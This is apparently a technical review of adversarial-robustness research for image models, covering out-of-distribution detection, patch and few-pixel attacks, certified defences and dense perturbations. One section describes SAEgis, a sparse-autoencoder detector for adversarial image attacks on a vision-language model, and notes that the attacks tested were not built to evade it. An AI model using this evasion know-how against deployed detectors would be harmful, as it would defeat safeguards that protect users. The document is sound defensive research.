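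*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) attributes the failures of feature-based scores partly to features that don't help distinguish familiar categories from new ones. On a set of new categories chosen to test ImageNet classifiers, ViM improved little on the plain Mahalanobis distance for vision transformers (a newer kind of image network), and sometimes did worse. Selecting the most useful feature directions helped more than either, but this required the right answers, which a real detector doesn't have. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 ways of training one network and four ways of training another, and found that higher accuracy on familiar images did not guarantee better detection of unfamiliar ones.

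Near-shift detection is still weak on a benchmark from September 2026. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) took unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set, which contains labelling mistakes. Annotators found 655 pictures whose subject belongs to none of the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) labelled as an electric ray. These pictures were collected in the same way as the normal ones, so a detector can't rely much on differences in style. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 scores, including ViM, on eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best combination detected only 35.6% of the unfamiliar images. For six of the eight classifiers, the best score was a version of the Mahalanobis distance.

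Detectors also raise more false alarms when familiar objects look different. Zhang and colleagues repeated their ImageNet tests with corrupted and restyled pictures of familiar objects added to the normal set. For most detectors, the AUROC on near shifts fell by more than 10 points out of 100. Many detectors give a blurred dog a score similar to an unknown animal's. Whether flagging the dog is a mistake depends on whether the alarm is meant to signal a new category or a poor image.

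Ink marks and colour charts, by contrast, affect only part of a picture, so they are closer to the sparse errors of earlier sections. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results for both. The feature residual had an AUROC of about 0.43 on ink marks, which is worse than guessing, and about 0.60 on colour charts. ViM reached 0.66 on ink marks but only about 0.42 on colour charts. A classifier learns features that separate its classes, so a mark unrelated to those classes may barely change the features. A feature residual can therefore miss errors that would be obvious in a pixel residual.

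### Sparse codes in vision-language models

In a sparse autoencoder, the code is typically longer than the input, but only a few of its entries are nonzero at a time. The robust deep autoencoder instead lets a sparse part of the input differ from its reconstruction and, as Zhou and Paffenroth stress, puts no sparsity penalty on the code. A detector built on a sparse autoencoder need not assume anything about how many pixels an attacker changed.

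*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) applies such a detector, called SAEgis, to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model that takes an image and a question and answers in text. The model represents an image as a series of vectors called tokens. The sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce each token from a code with 32,768 entries, called features, of which it keeps 64 active.

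The obvious score would be the autoencoder's reconstruction error, but it hardly differed between clean and attacked images. SAEgis instead looks at which features are active. To select them, it uses 800 clean and 100 attacked images. For each image and feature, it computes

(highest activation on any token) × ln(1 + number of tokens on which the feature is active)

A feature that peaks at 2 and is active on 9 tokens scores 2 × ln 10, or about 4.6. If it were active on 99 tokens, it would score about 9.2. The logarithm keeps weak activity across many tokens from outweighing a strong response on a few. SAEgis averages these scores over the attacked images, subtracts the average over the clean ones, and keeps the 256 features with the largest differences.

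A new image's score is the average number of these 256 features active per token. SAEgis sets its threshold for a 2% false-alarm rate on a separate set of only 100 clean images, so the threshold depends on the two or three highest scores.

The tests used two datasets of natural images and one of medical images, with three attacks that alter an image to make the model describe it wrongly. Tests across domains selected features on one dataset and looked for attacks on another. Tests across attacks selected features with an older attack, SSA-CWA, and looked for two newer ones. The average precision and recall, in per cent, were:

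| Detector | Within domain | Across domains | Across attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, one layer | 98 / 90 | 93 / 85 | 95 / 41 |
| SAEgis, three layers | 98 / 97 | 93 / 96 | 99 / 96 |
| Model's own vectors, three layers | 98 / 99 | 71 / 100 | 99 / 97 |
| Attention patterns (PIP) | 98 / 92 | 97 / 70 | 98 / 83 |

The third detector compares the model's internal vectors directly with their averages for clean and attacked images. It does as well as SAEgis within a domain and across attacks, so the sparse code helps mainly when the domain changes. Using several layers matters more for new attacks. SAEgis missed most of them when it used one layer close to the language model, while a layer near the start of the vision network still responded to their fine texture.

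The 2% false-alarm rate did not always hold in a new domain. When SAEgis used three layers, with features and a threshold from medical images, it flagged all 100 natural images altered by one of the newer attacks, but its precision of 81.9% implies that it also flagged about 22 of the 100 clean ones. The precision figures come from test sets in which half the images are attacked, so precision would be far lower where attacks are rare. None of the three attacks was designed to evade SAEgis, so its recall against such an attack is unknown.

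## How well do these methods handle attacks on a few pixels or one patch?

An attack on a few pixels or one small region produces a sparse error by definition, so sparse-error methods should be more likely to stop it than other deliberate attacks. Few-pixel attacks are usually measured by the number of pixels changed, so changing all three colour values of one pixel counts as one change.

### Few waves and few pixels

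Bafna and colleagues take their waves from the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses. Let the matrix F turn a picture x with n pixels into its n wave coefficients, x̂ = Fx, and let F⁻¹ turn the coefficients back into pixels. The method assumes that k coefficients carry nearly all of the picture and that the attacker has changed at most t pixels. It works with these counts directly, without replacing them by sums of absolute values as l1 decoding does. An algorithm called iterative hard thresholding starts with both x̂ and e at zero and repeats two updates:

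- x̂ ← the k largest entries of F(y − e)
- e ← the t largest entries of y − F⁻¹x̂

"Largest" means largest in absolute value. All other entries become zero, and both updates use the estimates from the previous round.

The five readings 2, 2, 2, 2 and 9 can represent a five-pixel picture made from one wave (the constant), with the last pixel altered. The first round estimates the signal as the mean, 3.4, and the error on the last pixel as 9, because the signal estimate was still zero. Subtracting that error leaves 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0, so the second round gives a signal of 1.6 and an error of 9 − 3.4 = 5.6. The third round gives 2.28 and 7.4, the fourth gives 1.92 and 6.72, and the estimates converge to a signal of 2 and an error of 7.

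The proof that this works in general rests on an uncertainty principle: a picture made of few waves cannot be concentrated on few pixels. Each wave spreads over the whole picture, so every entry of F is at most some small α in absolute value. For the Fourier transform α is 1/√n, and for the two-dimensional cosine transform it is at most 2/√n. A pixel value is therefore at most α times the sum of the absolute coefficients. With only k nonzero coefficients, that sum is at most √k times their Euclidean length, which gives

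largest pixel value ≤ α√k ‖x‖₂

When α is 1/√n, one pixel holds at most k/n of the picture's squared length, and t pixels hold at most tk/n. If tk/n is small, an error on t pixels cannot closely resemble a sum of k waves. Bafna and colleagues use this to prove a restricted isometry property for waves and pixels together when t is at most of order n/k. The algorithm then converges quickly, and the error in the k recovered coefficients has length at most a constant times √(kt/n) times the length of the neglected coefficients. Both results hold wherever the altered pixels are and whatever their values.

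For MNIST digits, n is 784 and Bafna and colleagues set k to 40, so n/k is 19.6. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures of the same size, k is 35 and n/k is 22.4. The theorem allows t up to a constant times n/k but does not specify the constant, so these ratios are not themselves limits on t. Putting the proof's tolerance of 0.1 into its inequalities gives a constant of about 1/250 for the Fourier transform. With that constant, a picture made of 40 waves would need about 10,000 pixels for the guarantee to cover even one altered pixel. The algorithm may tolerate far more altered pixels than the guarantee covers, as l1 decoding did in simulations, but for 784-pixel pictures the evidence has to come from experiments.

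### What the experiments found

Bafna and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures reduced to their k largest waves, which cost less than 1% in accuracy on MNIST and less than 2.5% on Fashion-MNIST. They then attacked it with two published methods. JSMA selects pixels by their influence on the classifier's output, up to a fixed number. The Carlini–Wagner l0 attack searches for the smallest set of pixels that fools the classifier. They also tested a printed-style patch on ImageNet photographs, with a different algorithm described below. The percentages of pictures classified correctly were:

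| Test | Clean | Attacked | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, JSMA, 30 pixels | 88.5 | 24.8 | 83.1 |
| MNIST, JSMA, 30 pixels | 98.7 | 41.0 | 86.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 87.8 | 0.0 | 85.7 |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 99.0 | 0.0 | 72.8 |
| ImageNet, patch | 76.4 | 12.0 | 59.7 |

The Carlini–Wagner results make the defence look slightly better than it would be in practice. The number of pixels this attack alters varies between pictures, and Bafna and colleagues gave the algorithm the correct number each time, which a real defender would not know. They also did not test an attack designed to survive the correction.

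Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) retested the method on MNIST with an attack designed to account for the detector. The attack needed to alter a median of 14.8 pixels. Carlini and Wagner had reported 15 for a classifier with no defence, so the correction gave no measurable protection. Tramèr and colleagues also doubted the original results because those implied more than 75% accuracy with 55 altered pixels, although earlier work had shown that altering 25 well-chosen pixels can change which digit a person sees.

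The retest does not refute the theorem, because about 15 pixels is far more than the proof covers at this picture size. The theorem also only limits how far the recovered picture can be from the original, and a classifier can still mislabel a picture that is close to it.

### Why a patch is hard to undo but easier to find

The patch in the ImageNet test had to be about 80 pixels across to fool the classifier, which is roughly 5,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 picture. With that many pixels altered, the condition on n/k would require every photograph to consist of fewer than ten waves, even if the unknown constant were 1. Large pictures are usually sparse only within small blocks, each of which needs a few waves of its own. Correcting each block separately works if the altered pixels are spread across many blocks, but a patch covers some blocks completely and leaves no original pixels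 from which to recover them.

Contiguity also leaves far fewer possible error locations to search. The number of ways to choose 5,000 scattered pixels from 50,176 has about 7,000 digits, while an 80 by 80 square has only 145 × 145 = 21,025 possible positions. Patchwise iterative hard thresholding tries them all. For each position, it assumes that the whole error lies inside the square and runs the two updates under that assumption. It then picks the position that leaves the rest of the picture with the sparsest set of waves.

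In the test on 700 photographs, the classifier's top prediction was "toaster" for 85.7% of the patched pictures before correction and 4.7% after. Accuracy did not fully recover, but some loss is unavoidable when the patch hides the object. The retest covered only the few-pixel version of the defence, so it does not show how well the patch search would work against an attacker who planned for it.

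### Other signs of a patch

Later defences keep the assumption that the error is confined to a region and drop the waves. Many protect object detectors, which despite their name are perception models and not alarms: they draw a labelled box around each object in a picture. A typical attacker wears or carries a patch that stops the model from drawing a box around them. The defences look for different signs:

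- **Saliency.** A patch strong enough to override the rest of the picture tends to cause unusually high activations inside the network. Themis looks for dense areas of activity in the first layer, covers each in turn, and raises an alarm if covering one changes the model's output. Z-Mask compares activations in early and late layers with those for clean pictures.
- **Entropy.** Optimised patches often look like noise. Jedi measures how unpredictable the pixel values are in a sliding window, then uses an autoencoder to complete the outline of the suspicious area. LGS looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and smooths them.
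- **Segmentation and detection.** SAC trains a network to outline patches, while Adyolo and NAPGuard train object detectors to find them as one more kind of object. PAD looks for regions that do not belong with their surroundings and traces them with Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model.
- **Reconstruction.** NutNet and DIFFender use generative models of images to find regions that are unlike clean pictures, in the spirit of the autoencoder residuals described earlier.

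Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches under the same conditions in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They made 94 patches with 13 attacks on 11 object detectors and pasted them into 94,000 images. Their main measure is average precision (AP) for people, which rises as a detector finds more of the people and falls as it draws false boxes, with a maximum of 100. The table gives the average AP over the attacks that hide people, and the lowest AP for any combination of attack and detector.

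| Defence | Sign it looks for | Average AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | Reconstruction | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | Segmentation | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | Patch detection | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | Pixel changes | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Adyolo | Patch detection | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | Segmentation | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | Entropy | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Z-Mask | Saliency | 56.7 | 6.4 |
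| DIFFender | Reconstruction | 56.2 | 12.0 |

None of the signs these methods look for is clearly the best. The two reconstruction methods rank first and last, and the two segmentation methods differ by 15 points. PAD takes about 30 seconds per picture, which is too slow for live video.

How accurately a defence located a patch was a poor predictor of how well it protected the model. NAPGuard's outlines matched the true patches best, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose outlines were only average. A defence doesn't need exact outlines because hiding part of a patch may be enough to stop it working, but a mask that spills onto a person can hide the person too. In tests with printed patches, PAD mistook people for patches and masked them, and several defences that had done worse than PAD on digital images did better than it.

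Some attacks use generative models to make patches that resemble ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon. NAPGuard raised AP from 36.6 to 79.2 against T-SEA, an attack whose patches do not look natural, but only from 71.2 to 74.0 against the natural-looking DM-NAP. Natural-looking patches did much less harm to begin with, so NAPGuard had less AP to recover. Every other defence in that comparison ended with a higher AP against DM-NAP than against T-SEA. Natural-looking patches are also harder to locate. The overlap between NAPGuard's outlines and the true patches, as a share of the area covered by either, was 77% for T-SEA, 35% for DM-NAP and 11% for GNAP, another attack that makes natural-looking patches.

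Zheng and colleagues concluded that the defences did poorly on natural-looking patches because they had been trained on too few kinds of patch. A common explanation had been that such patches lack the fine, high-frequency detail that defences use to find them, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in this detail. Retraining three of the defences on the new pictures raised AP by about 15 points on average. Against a type of patch absent from its new training data, SAC's AP rose from 4.2 to 71.3, though Adyolo's rose only from 18.3 to 22.4 against the same type. A learned patch finder therefore depends on the patches it was trained on, unlike Patchwise iterative hard thresholding, which uses information only about clean pictures.

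### Counting patches and evading thresholds

Many saliency and entropy methods use a fixed threshold to decide which activations or regions are suspicious, and an attacker can keep a patch's effect just below it. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) instead treats the output of the perception model's first layer as a two-dimensional map and applies 20 thresholds, from zero to 95% of the map's highest value. At each threshold, it marks the positions with higher values and groups adjacent marks into clusters. It then records the number of marks, the number of clusters and two measures of how spread out the clusters are. A patch changes how these four quantities vary with the threshold, and a small neural network learns to recognise the change.

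Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained SpaNN on pictures with one patch and tested it on pictures with up to four. On ImageNet, with attacks that had succeeded in changing the label, the percentages of clean and attacked pictures that each detector judged correctly were:

| Patches | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 89.1 | 69.8 |
| 2 | 96.6 | 63.9 | 83.0 | 75.8 |
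| 4 | 97.3 | 57.8 | 80.0 | 88.7 |

Themis works best with one patch, and its performance drops sharply with two because it covers only one candidate region at a time. Covering one patch changes nothing if the other still controls the label. For a similar reason, Themis and Jedi are close to guessing when a patch fails to fool the classifier, at 59% and 50% for single patches. SpaNN does not use the final label, so it detects failed attacks almost as well as successful ones, which is useful to an operator who wants to know about attempted attacks.

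Object detection is harder. SpaNN gave the correct answer for 90% of pictures in a standard set of street scenes with one effective, natural-looking patch per person, and for 86% in a more varied set. Error rates this high would produce far too many false alarms on continuous video.

It is less clear how well these defences withstand detector-aware attacks. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, such an attack easily bypassed SAC, and smoother patches bypassed LGS, while PAD was almost unaffected. They attribute PAD's result to the difficulty of optimising an attack through a complex segmentation model, so the result may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They also rate Jedi and Z-Mask as fairly robust, reasoning that a patch with low entropy or weak activations loses its ability to deceive the model.

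The SpaNN experiments complicate that verdict for Jedi. Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained patches both to hide people and to lower SpaNN's score, with seven weights on evading SpaNN. As the weight rose, the patches' ability to hide people fell faster than SpaNN's ability to detect the patches. Although the patches weren't trained to evade Jedi or Themis, they cut both methods' detection rates well below those their inventors reported under detector-aware attack. Part of the drop is harmless, because both methods ignore patches that no longer fool the model. NAPGuard performed well at all but the highest weight, where it failed badly.

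An attacker can also alter a large area instead of a small patch. Adversarial clothing covers most of a person with a printed texture, so cutting out the altered area would also remove the person. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes the object detector itself more robust by training it on images that contain both strong small patches and faint changes everywhere. The trained detector reached an AP of 60.2 and 56.4 against two kinds of adversarial clothing, in tests where the attacker knew the defence. It does not locate the alteration.

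### Certificates from deleting pixels

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer for a particular picture. It doesn't require a model of clean pictures or the recovery of e. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) obtains certificates against few-pixel attacks by discarding most of the picture.

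Their method keeps k pixels chosen at random, deletes the rest, and asks a classifier trained on such fragments for a label. It does this many times and returns the most frequent label. Suppose an attacker has altered ρ of the picture's d pixels. A fragment that happens to contain none of them is identical to the fragment from the clean picture, so its vote cannot change. The share of fragments that contain at least one altered pixel is

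Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The attack can therefore raise or lower any label's share of the votes by at most Δ. If the winning label's share on the clean picture exceeds ½ + Δ, it still has a majority after any attack on ρ pixels.

For an MNIST digit, d is 784. With k = 45 and ρ = 8, Δ is about 0.38, so the winning label needs 88% of the votes. With ρ = 11 it needs 98%, and with ρ = 12, Δ exceeds one half and no certificate is possible. Keeping only 5 pixels would lower Δ for 8 altered pixels to 0.05, but the method would then identify only about 32% of digits, compared with about 97% for 45. (The classifier must also be able to tell a deleted pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi store each grey value s as the pair s and 1 − s, and a deleted pixel as two zeros.)

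When it kept 45 pixels of each image, the method certified more than half of the MNIST test digits against any change to 8 pixels. On ImageNet the median certificate was 16 pixels. A parallel method that added random noise instead of deleting pixels had median certificates of 4 pixels on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet. Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier, and the median attack needed to change 31 pixels, compared with 22 for the best earlier defence. The method reduced accuracy by about 2.3% and had to run the network many times for every picture. Each certificate also has a small probability of being wrong because the vote shares come from random samples, though more samples can reduce that probability.

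These certificates hold wherever the altered pixels are, so they also cover patches, but only tiny ones. A limit of 8 pixels is too small to cover a 3 by 3 patch, and a limit of 16 pixels covers a 4 by 4 patch in an image of 50,176 pixels.

### Certificates from two rounds of masks

A certificate for larger patches has to rely on the patch's pixels being next to each other. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang and colleagues, 2021) does this with a set of square masks, chosen so that any patch up to a given size fits inside at least one of them. It works with any image classifier.

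According to *PatchCURE* (2023), if neighbouring masks are s pixels apart and the patch is p pixels wide, the masks must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a 2 by 2 patch in a picture of 6 by 6 pixels, s = 3 gives a minimum width of 4 pixels. Four masks are then enough for at least one to cover the whole patch, wherever it is. Each mask covers rows 1–4 or 3–6 and columns 1–4 or 3–6.

Suppose the picture shows a stop sign, and a patch in the top left corner makes the classifier label it "speed limit". In the first round, PatchCleanser applies each mask to the picture in turn. The top left mask hides the patch, so the classifier outputs "stop sign". The other three masks leave the patch visible, and the output is still "speed limit". The disagreement is a sign of an attack, but a majority vote would choose the wrong label.

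In the second round, PatchCleanser tests the minority answer by keeping the top left mask in place and adding each of the four masks in turn. The patch stays hidden each time, so all four answers are "stop sign", and the method returns that label.

A cleverer attacker might try to get a wrong minority answer accepted. Suppose the patch makes the classifier answer "give way" when the top right mask is on. PatchCleanser accepts that answer only if it stays the same whichever second mask is added. Adding the top left mask hides the patch, so the classifier answers "stop sign" and PatchCleanser rejects "give way". If all the first-round answers agree, the shared answer must be right, because one of the masks has hidden the patch.

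The argument requires only that the classifier give the clean picture the right label under every pair of masks. Anyone with a labelled test picture can check this without simulating an attack. The share of test pictures that pass is the certified accuracy, which *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes as a lower bound on accuracy under any patch attack of the stated size.

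The example also shows that using fewer checks means hiding more of the picture. Four large masks need only 10 checks, counting single masks as well as pairs, but the worst pair hides 28 of the 36 pixels. With masks one pixel apart, each mask is 2 by 2 and the worst pair hides only 8 pixels, but there are 25 masks and 325 checks. For a 224 by 224 picture and a patch 32 pixels wide, which is 2% of the area, 36 masks are enough if each is 64 pixels wide. An ordinary picture then takes 36 runs of the classifier when all the answers agree and 72 when one differs, while certifying a test picture takes 666 runs.

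With a patch of that size, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet was 62.1%, and its accuracy on clean images was 83.9%. For a patch covering 3% of the image, training the classifier on especially damaging masks instead of random ones raised certified accuracy from 58.1% to 62.3%. Two years later, *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still treated PatchCleanser as the state of the art for images with a single label, and extended it to images with several.

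Certificates also exist for object detectors, but with greater drawbacks. ObjectSeeker divides the picture with 30 horizontal and 30 vertical lines and hides each side of each line in turn, which makes 120 masked pictures. When Zheng and colleagues attacked the object detector YOLOv3 with one T-SEA patch, AP was 69.2 with ObjectSeeker and 87.4 with NutNet, which offers no proof. This test shows ObjectSeeker's lower accuracy but not the benefit of its certificate, which also guards against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Li and colleagues object that certified methods are slow and work only for very small alterations. That is fair for ablation and for several patches at once, but less so for one patch covering 2% of a picture.

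### Few-pixel attacks in 2026

Most robust classifiers get their robustness from adversarial training, which means training on attacked pictures, and not from recovering errors. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measures how such models withstand few-pixel attacks. It introduces an attack called GRS, which repeatedly swaps a few of the altered pixels for new ones. The classifier's gradient suggests which pixels to swap and what values to give them, and GRS keeps a swap only if it moves the classifier closer to an error. The study also ran sparse-AutoAttack, the standard combination of three attacks. These percentages of pictures were still classified correctly after all of them:

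| Models | Pixels changed | Still correct |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 10 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, five trained on l-infinity attacks | 20 | 2.6 to 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10, four trained on l2 attacks | 20 | 3.9 to 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10, two trained on few-pixel attacks | 20 | 31.9 and 56.3 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 20 | 15.0 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 50 | 2.0 |
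| ImageNet, four trained on l-infinity attacks | 50 | 3.2 to 23.4 |

Twenty pixels make up 2% of a CIFAR-10 image, and 50 make up 0.1% of an ImageNet image. Robustness to small changes across the whole image carries over poorly to large changes in a few pixels. Training on few-pixel attacks helps much more, but even the best model trained this way fails on over 40% of the images.

The figures are upper limits, because a better attack could lower them. The model that kept 56.3% had classified at least 80% of the pictures correctly under the gradient-based attack used in its training. A random search that ignores gradients lowered this to 61.4%, and GRS lowered it to 58.0%.

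A certificate can only underestimate robustness. Levine and Feizi's median of 16 pixels on ImageNet means that at least half of the images were safe from every attack that alters up to 16 pixels. With 20 altered pixels, the ordinary ImageNet model in the 2026 study kept an accuracy of 15.0%, and the best of the others kept 42.9%. The comparison is rough because the budgets and classifiers differ, but Levine and Feizi's 2019 method, which discards most of the image, appears to be at least as robust as models that use the whole image.

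## Why do they miss small changes spread over the whole image?

An attacker who can edit a digital file can change every pixel, not just a few pixels or a patch. Shifting each pixel value by a few brightness levels is often harder to see, and it can mislead a classifier with many inputs just as badly.

### The most damaging change under each limit

Take a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. The label depends on whether the score is above some level. An error e moves the score by w·e, and the most damaging e depends on which measure of its size has a limit ε:

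- **l1 limit.** A unit of change at entry i moves the score by |wᵢ|, so the attacker should spend the whole budget on the entry with the largest weight. The score moves by ε times that weight.
- **l2 limit.** The best e points in the same direction as w, so e = εw/‖w‖₂, and the score moves by ε‖w‖₂.
- **l-infinity limit.** The entries do not compete for a shared budget. Each one moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the score moves by ε‖w‖₁.

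For a linear score with weights w = (6, −3, 2) and a perturbation of size at most ε = 1, the perturbation that raises the score most is (1, 0, 0) if size is measured by the ℓ1 norm, (6/7, −3/7, 2/7) by the ℓ2 norm, and (1, −1, 1) by the ℓ∞ norm. These raise the score by 6, 7 and 11, respectively.

Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, which makes the best l1-bounded change a little less sparse. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows that the attacker moves the entry with the largest weight to 0 or 1, then the next largest, and so on until the budget ε runs out. If the clean values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each can move by one half on average, so the best change touches slightly more than 2ε entries. With ε = 12, the budget Croce and Hein use for CIFAR-10, that is about 25 of 3,072 values.

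The strongest attack under an l-infinity limit changes every value that has a nonzero weight. If all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image have weights of equal size, shifting each value by 8/255 moves the score as much as changing about 4,700 values by the full range from black to white. That is roughly the number of values in a square 40 pixels across, counting all three colours. The attack brightens the picture slightly if the weights are all positive and adds a faint texture if their signs vary, but the score moves equally far in both cases.

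Small changes add up to a large shift in the score only if their signs are right. If each value moves by 8/255 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is √150,528, or about 388, times 8/255. That is about 12 full-range changes instead of 4,700, which is why camera noise of the same size does little harm.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this argument to explain why classifiers are so easy to fool. As the number of input values grows, the l-infinity size of the attack stays fixed, but its effect on the score grows in proportion. To attack a neural network, they replaced w with the gradient, which gives the weights of the best linear approximation near the input, and called this the fast gradient sign method.

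A linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits. Its error rate rose to 99% when an attack shifted every pixel by 0.25, a large change that still leaves the digits readable. The same attack made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of digits. Training a network on digits with random shifts of 0.25 hardly helped, leaving its error rate under attack at 86.2%, while training on attacked digits reduced it to 17.9%.

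### No clean entries to outvote the bad ones

l1 decoding needs every nonzero vector in the range of A to have most of its l1 mass off the support of the error. When the support is the whole image, there is no mass off it, so the condition fails for every dictionary.

Suppose a classifier gives the five readings weights of 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1, so that five clean readings of 2 have a score of 2. An attacker can raise the score to 2.5 by changing the first reading to 2.5. From these readings, l1 regression recovers the clean value of 2 and leaves a residual of 0.5 on the first reading, which is exactly the attacker's change.

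The attacker can reach the same score by moving every reading by 0.1, giving 2.1, 1.9, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.1. l1 regression now returns 2.1, with residuals of −0.2 on the second and fourth readings and zero on the rest. A detector would flag only those two readings, although all five are off by 0.1.

This is consistent with Wright and Ma's proof of dense error correction for faces, which requires some pixels to be uncorrupted and does not cover every pattern of error signs. A sign attack changes every pixel, and the attacker chooses the signs deliberately.

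### Two clean signals, one input

No algorithm can recover e exactly if the only constraint is that each entry of e has magnitude at most ε. Suppose two valid clean signals, x₁ and x₂, differ by at most 2ε at every entry. Their midpoint is within ε of both, so an attack could have produced it from either one, and no algorithm can determine which from the input alone.

Two photographs of a wall might differ only in brightness, with one 16 steps lighter throughout. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8 steps can turn both into the same picture. The photographs are 2ε√n apart in Euclidean length, where ε is the attacker's limit and n is the number of values, so any estimate of the original made from that picture is at least ε√n from one of them. With ε = 8/255 and 150,528 values, that is about 12.2, the full length of the perturbation. In the worst case, no algorithm can do better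 than returning the input unchanged.

When errors are sparse, a good dictionary prevents this ambiguity because its signals differ in too many entries for sparse errors to account for the difference. No dictionary can prevent it when the errors are dense and bounded by ε. A small enough change in the coefficients always gives a second signal within 2ε of the first, so the same observation could have come from either.

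Theorems that allow noise in every entry therefore guarantee only an approximate answer. *Exact recoverability from dense corrupted observations via L1 minimization* (2011) shows that when small dense errors accompany large sparse ones, the recovery error is at most proportional to the dense noise. Candès and Randall prove a similar bound that includes the error of the ideal least-squares estimate. That error alone can be as large as the dense error if the dense error lies in the range of the matrix A.

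Such a bound is useful for sensor noise, because a small random error in the recovered signal rarely matters. It is much less useful against an attacker who has chosen a small error that changes the label, because a recovered image that is accurate to within the size of the attack may still contain the attack.

The ambiguity between x and e rules out exact recovery of the error, but a classifier may still get the label right. Both photographs of the wall show a wall, and people usually still recognise the object in an attacked picture.

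### Hiding below the noise threshold

A detector for real images has to ignore small residuals, because no dictionary reproduces a photograph exactly. Suppose the residuals of clean images follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the detector flags any value whose residual exceeds 0.06 in absolute value. Suppose also that an attacker shifts every value up or down by the same amount, and assume for now that the fitted signal does not change. Residual energy is the sum of the squared residuals.

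| Shift of each value | Values flagged | Rise in residual energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27% | – |
| 2/255 | 0.49% | 15% |
| 4/255 | 1.3% | 62% |
| 8/255 (about 0.031) | 7.6% | 246% |

With the largest shift, the number of flagged values rises from about 400 to about 11,500, but more than 92% of the altered values still go unflagged. The flags are scattered over the whole image, so the occlusion map shows specks rather than a region. About 73% of the flagged values have no flagged neighbour above, below or to either side in the same colour channel, and a method that favours contiguous regions would tend to erase them. Soft thresholding at 0.06 also fails to correct the image, because the error it estimates has an l1 norm of about 100, while the true error has an l1 norm of about 4,700.

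In this idealised setting, a detector could still detect a problem. When the noise is independent and has the same known level in every image, a clean image's residual energy varies by only about 0.4% by chance, so a rise of 15% would be unmistakable. The number of flagged values would also reveal the largest shifts.

Real images differ in noise level. Suppose the typical residual is 0.01 in a picture of clear sky and 0.05 in a picture of gravel, whose fine detail the dictionary reproduces badly. Shifting every pixel value in the sky picture by 8/255 raises its typical residual to √(0.01² + 0.031²), or about 0.033. That is well below the 0.05 of the unaltered gravel, so any fixed threshold that accepts the gravel also accepts the attacked sky.

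Estimating the noise separately for each image causes a different problem, because the estimate then includes the attack. In the example with noise of 0.02, the 8/255 shift raises the standard deviation of the residuals to 0.037. A threshold of three standard deviations therefore rises from 0.06 to about 0.11 and flags only 0.003% of the values, fewer than it flags in the clean image.

Refitting also hides some of the change. A detector fits a signal to the altered input before it computes residuals, so the fit absorbs any part of e that resembles a signal. If A has half as many columns as rows and the signs of e are random, a least-squares fit absorbs about half of the added energy. If an attacker adds 0.1 to all five readings, the fit absorbs the whole change and every residual is zero.

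Some attacks are too small for even the idealised energy test to detect. Ford and colleagues found an adversarial change to one ImageNet photograph of a panda with a Euclidean length of 0.189. Adding this change to the noise in the example would raise the residual energy by about 0.06%, well within the chance variation. If the change were spread evenly over the image, it would move each value by about 0.0005, or an eighth of a brightness step. An ordinary image file would round such changes away, so this attacker would need direct access to the classifier's input or have to change fewer values by whole steps.

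### How concentrated are real attacks?

Some of the attacks in the previous section are designed to be sparse and a sign attack is designed to be dense, but an attack with an l1 limit could be either, even if the limit is small. On an image of 150,528 values, an l1 budget of 20 is enough to change 20 values by the full range or every value by 0.00013. If all the weights of a linear model are equal, its score moves by the same amount however the budget is divided among the values.

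Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much l1 attacks depend on large changes. They ran three attacks on six ordinarily trained classifiers, then capped the change to any single value and reran each attack with the same total budget. In all 18 combinations of attack and classifier, some cap of 32/255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. With the tightest such cap for each combination, the attacks kept a median of 97% of that rate.

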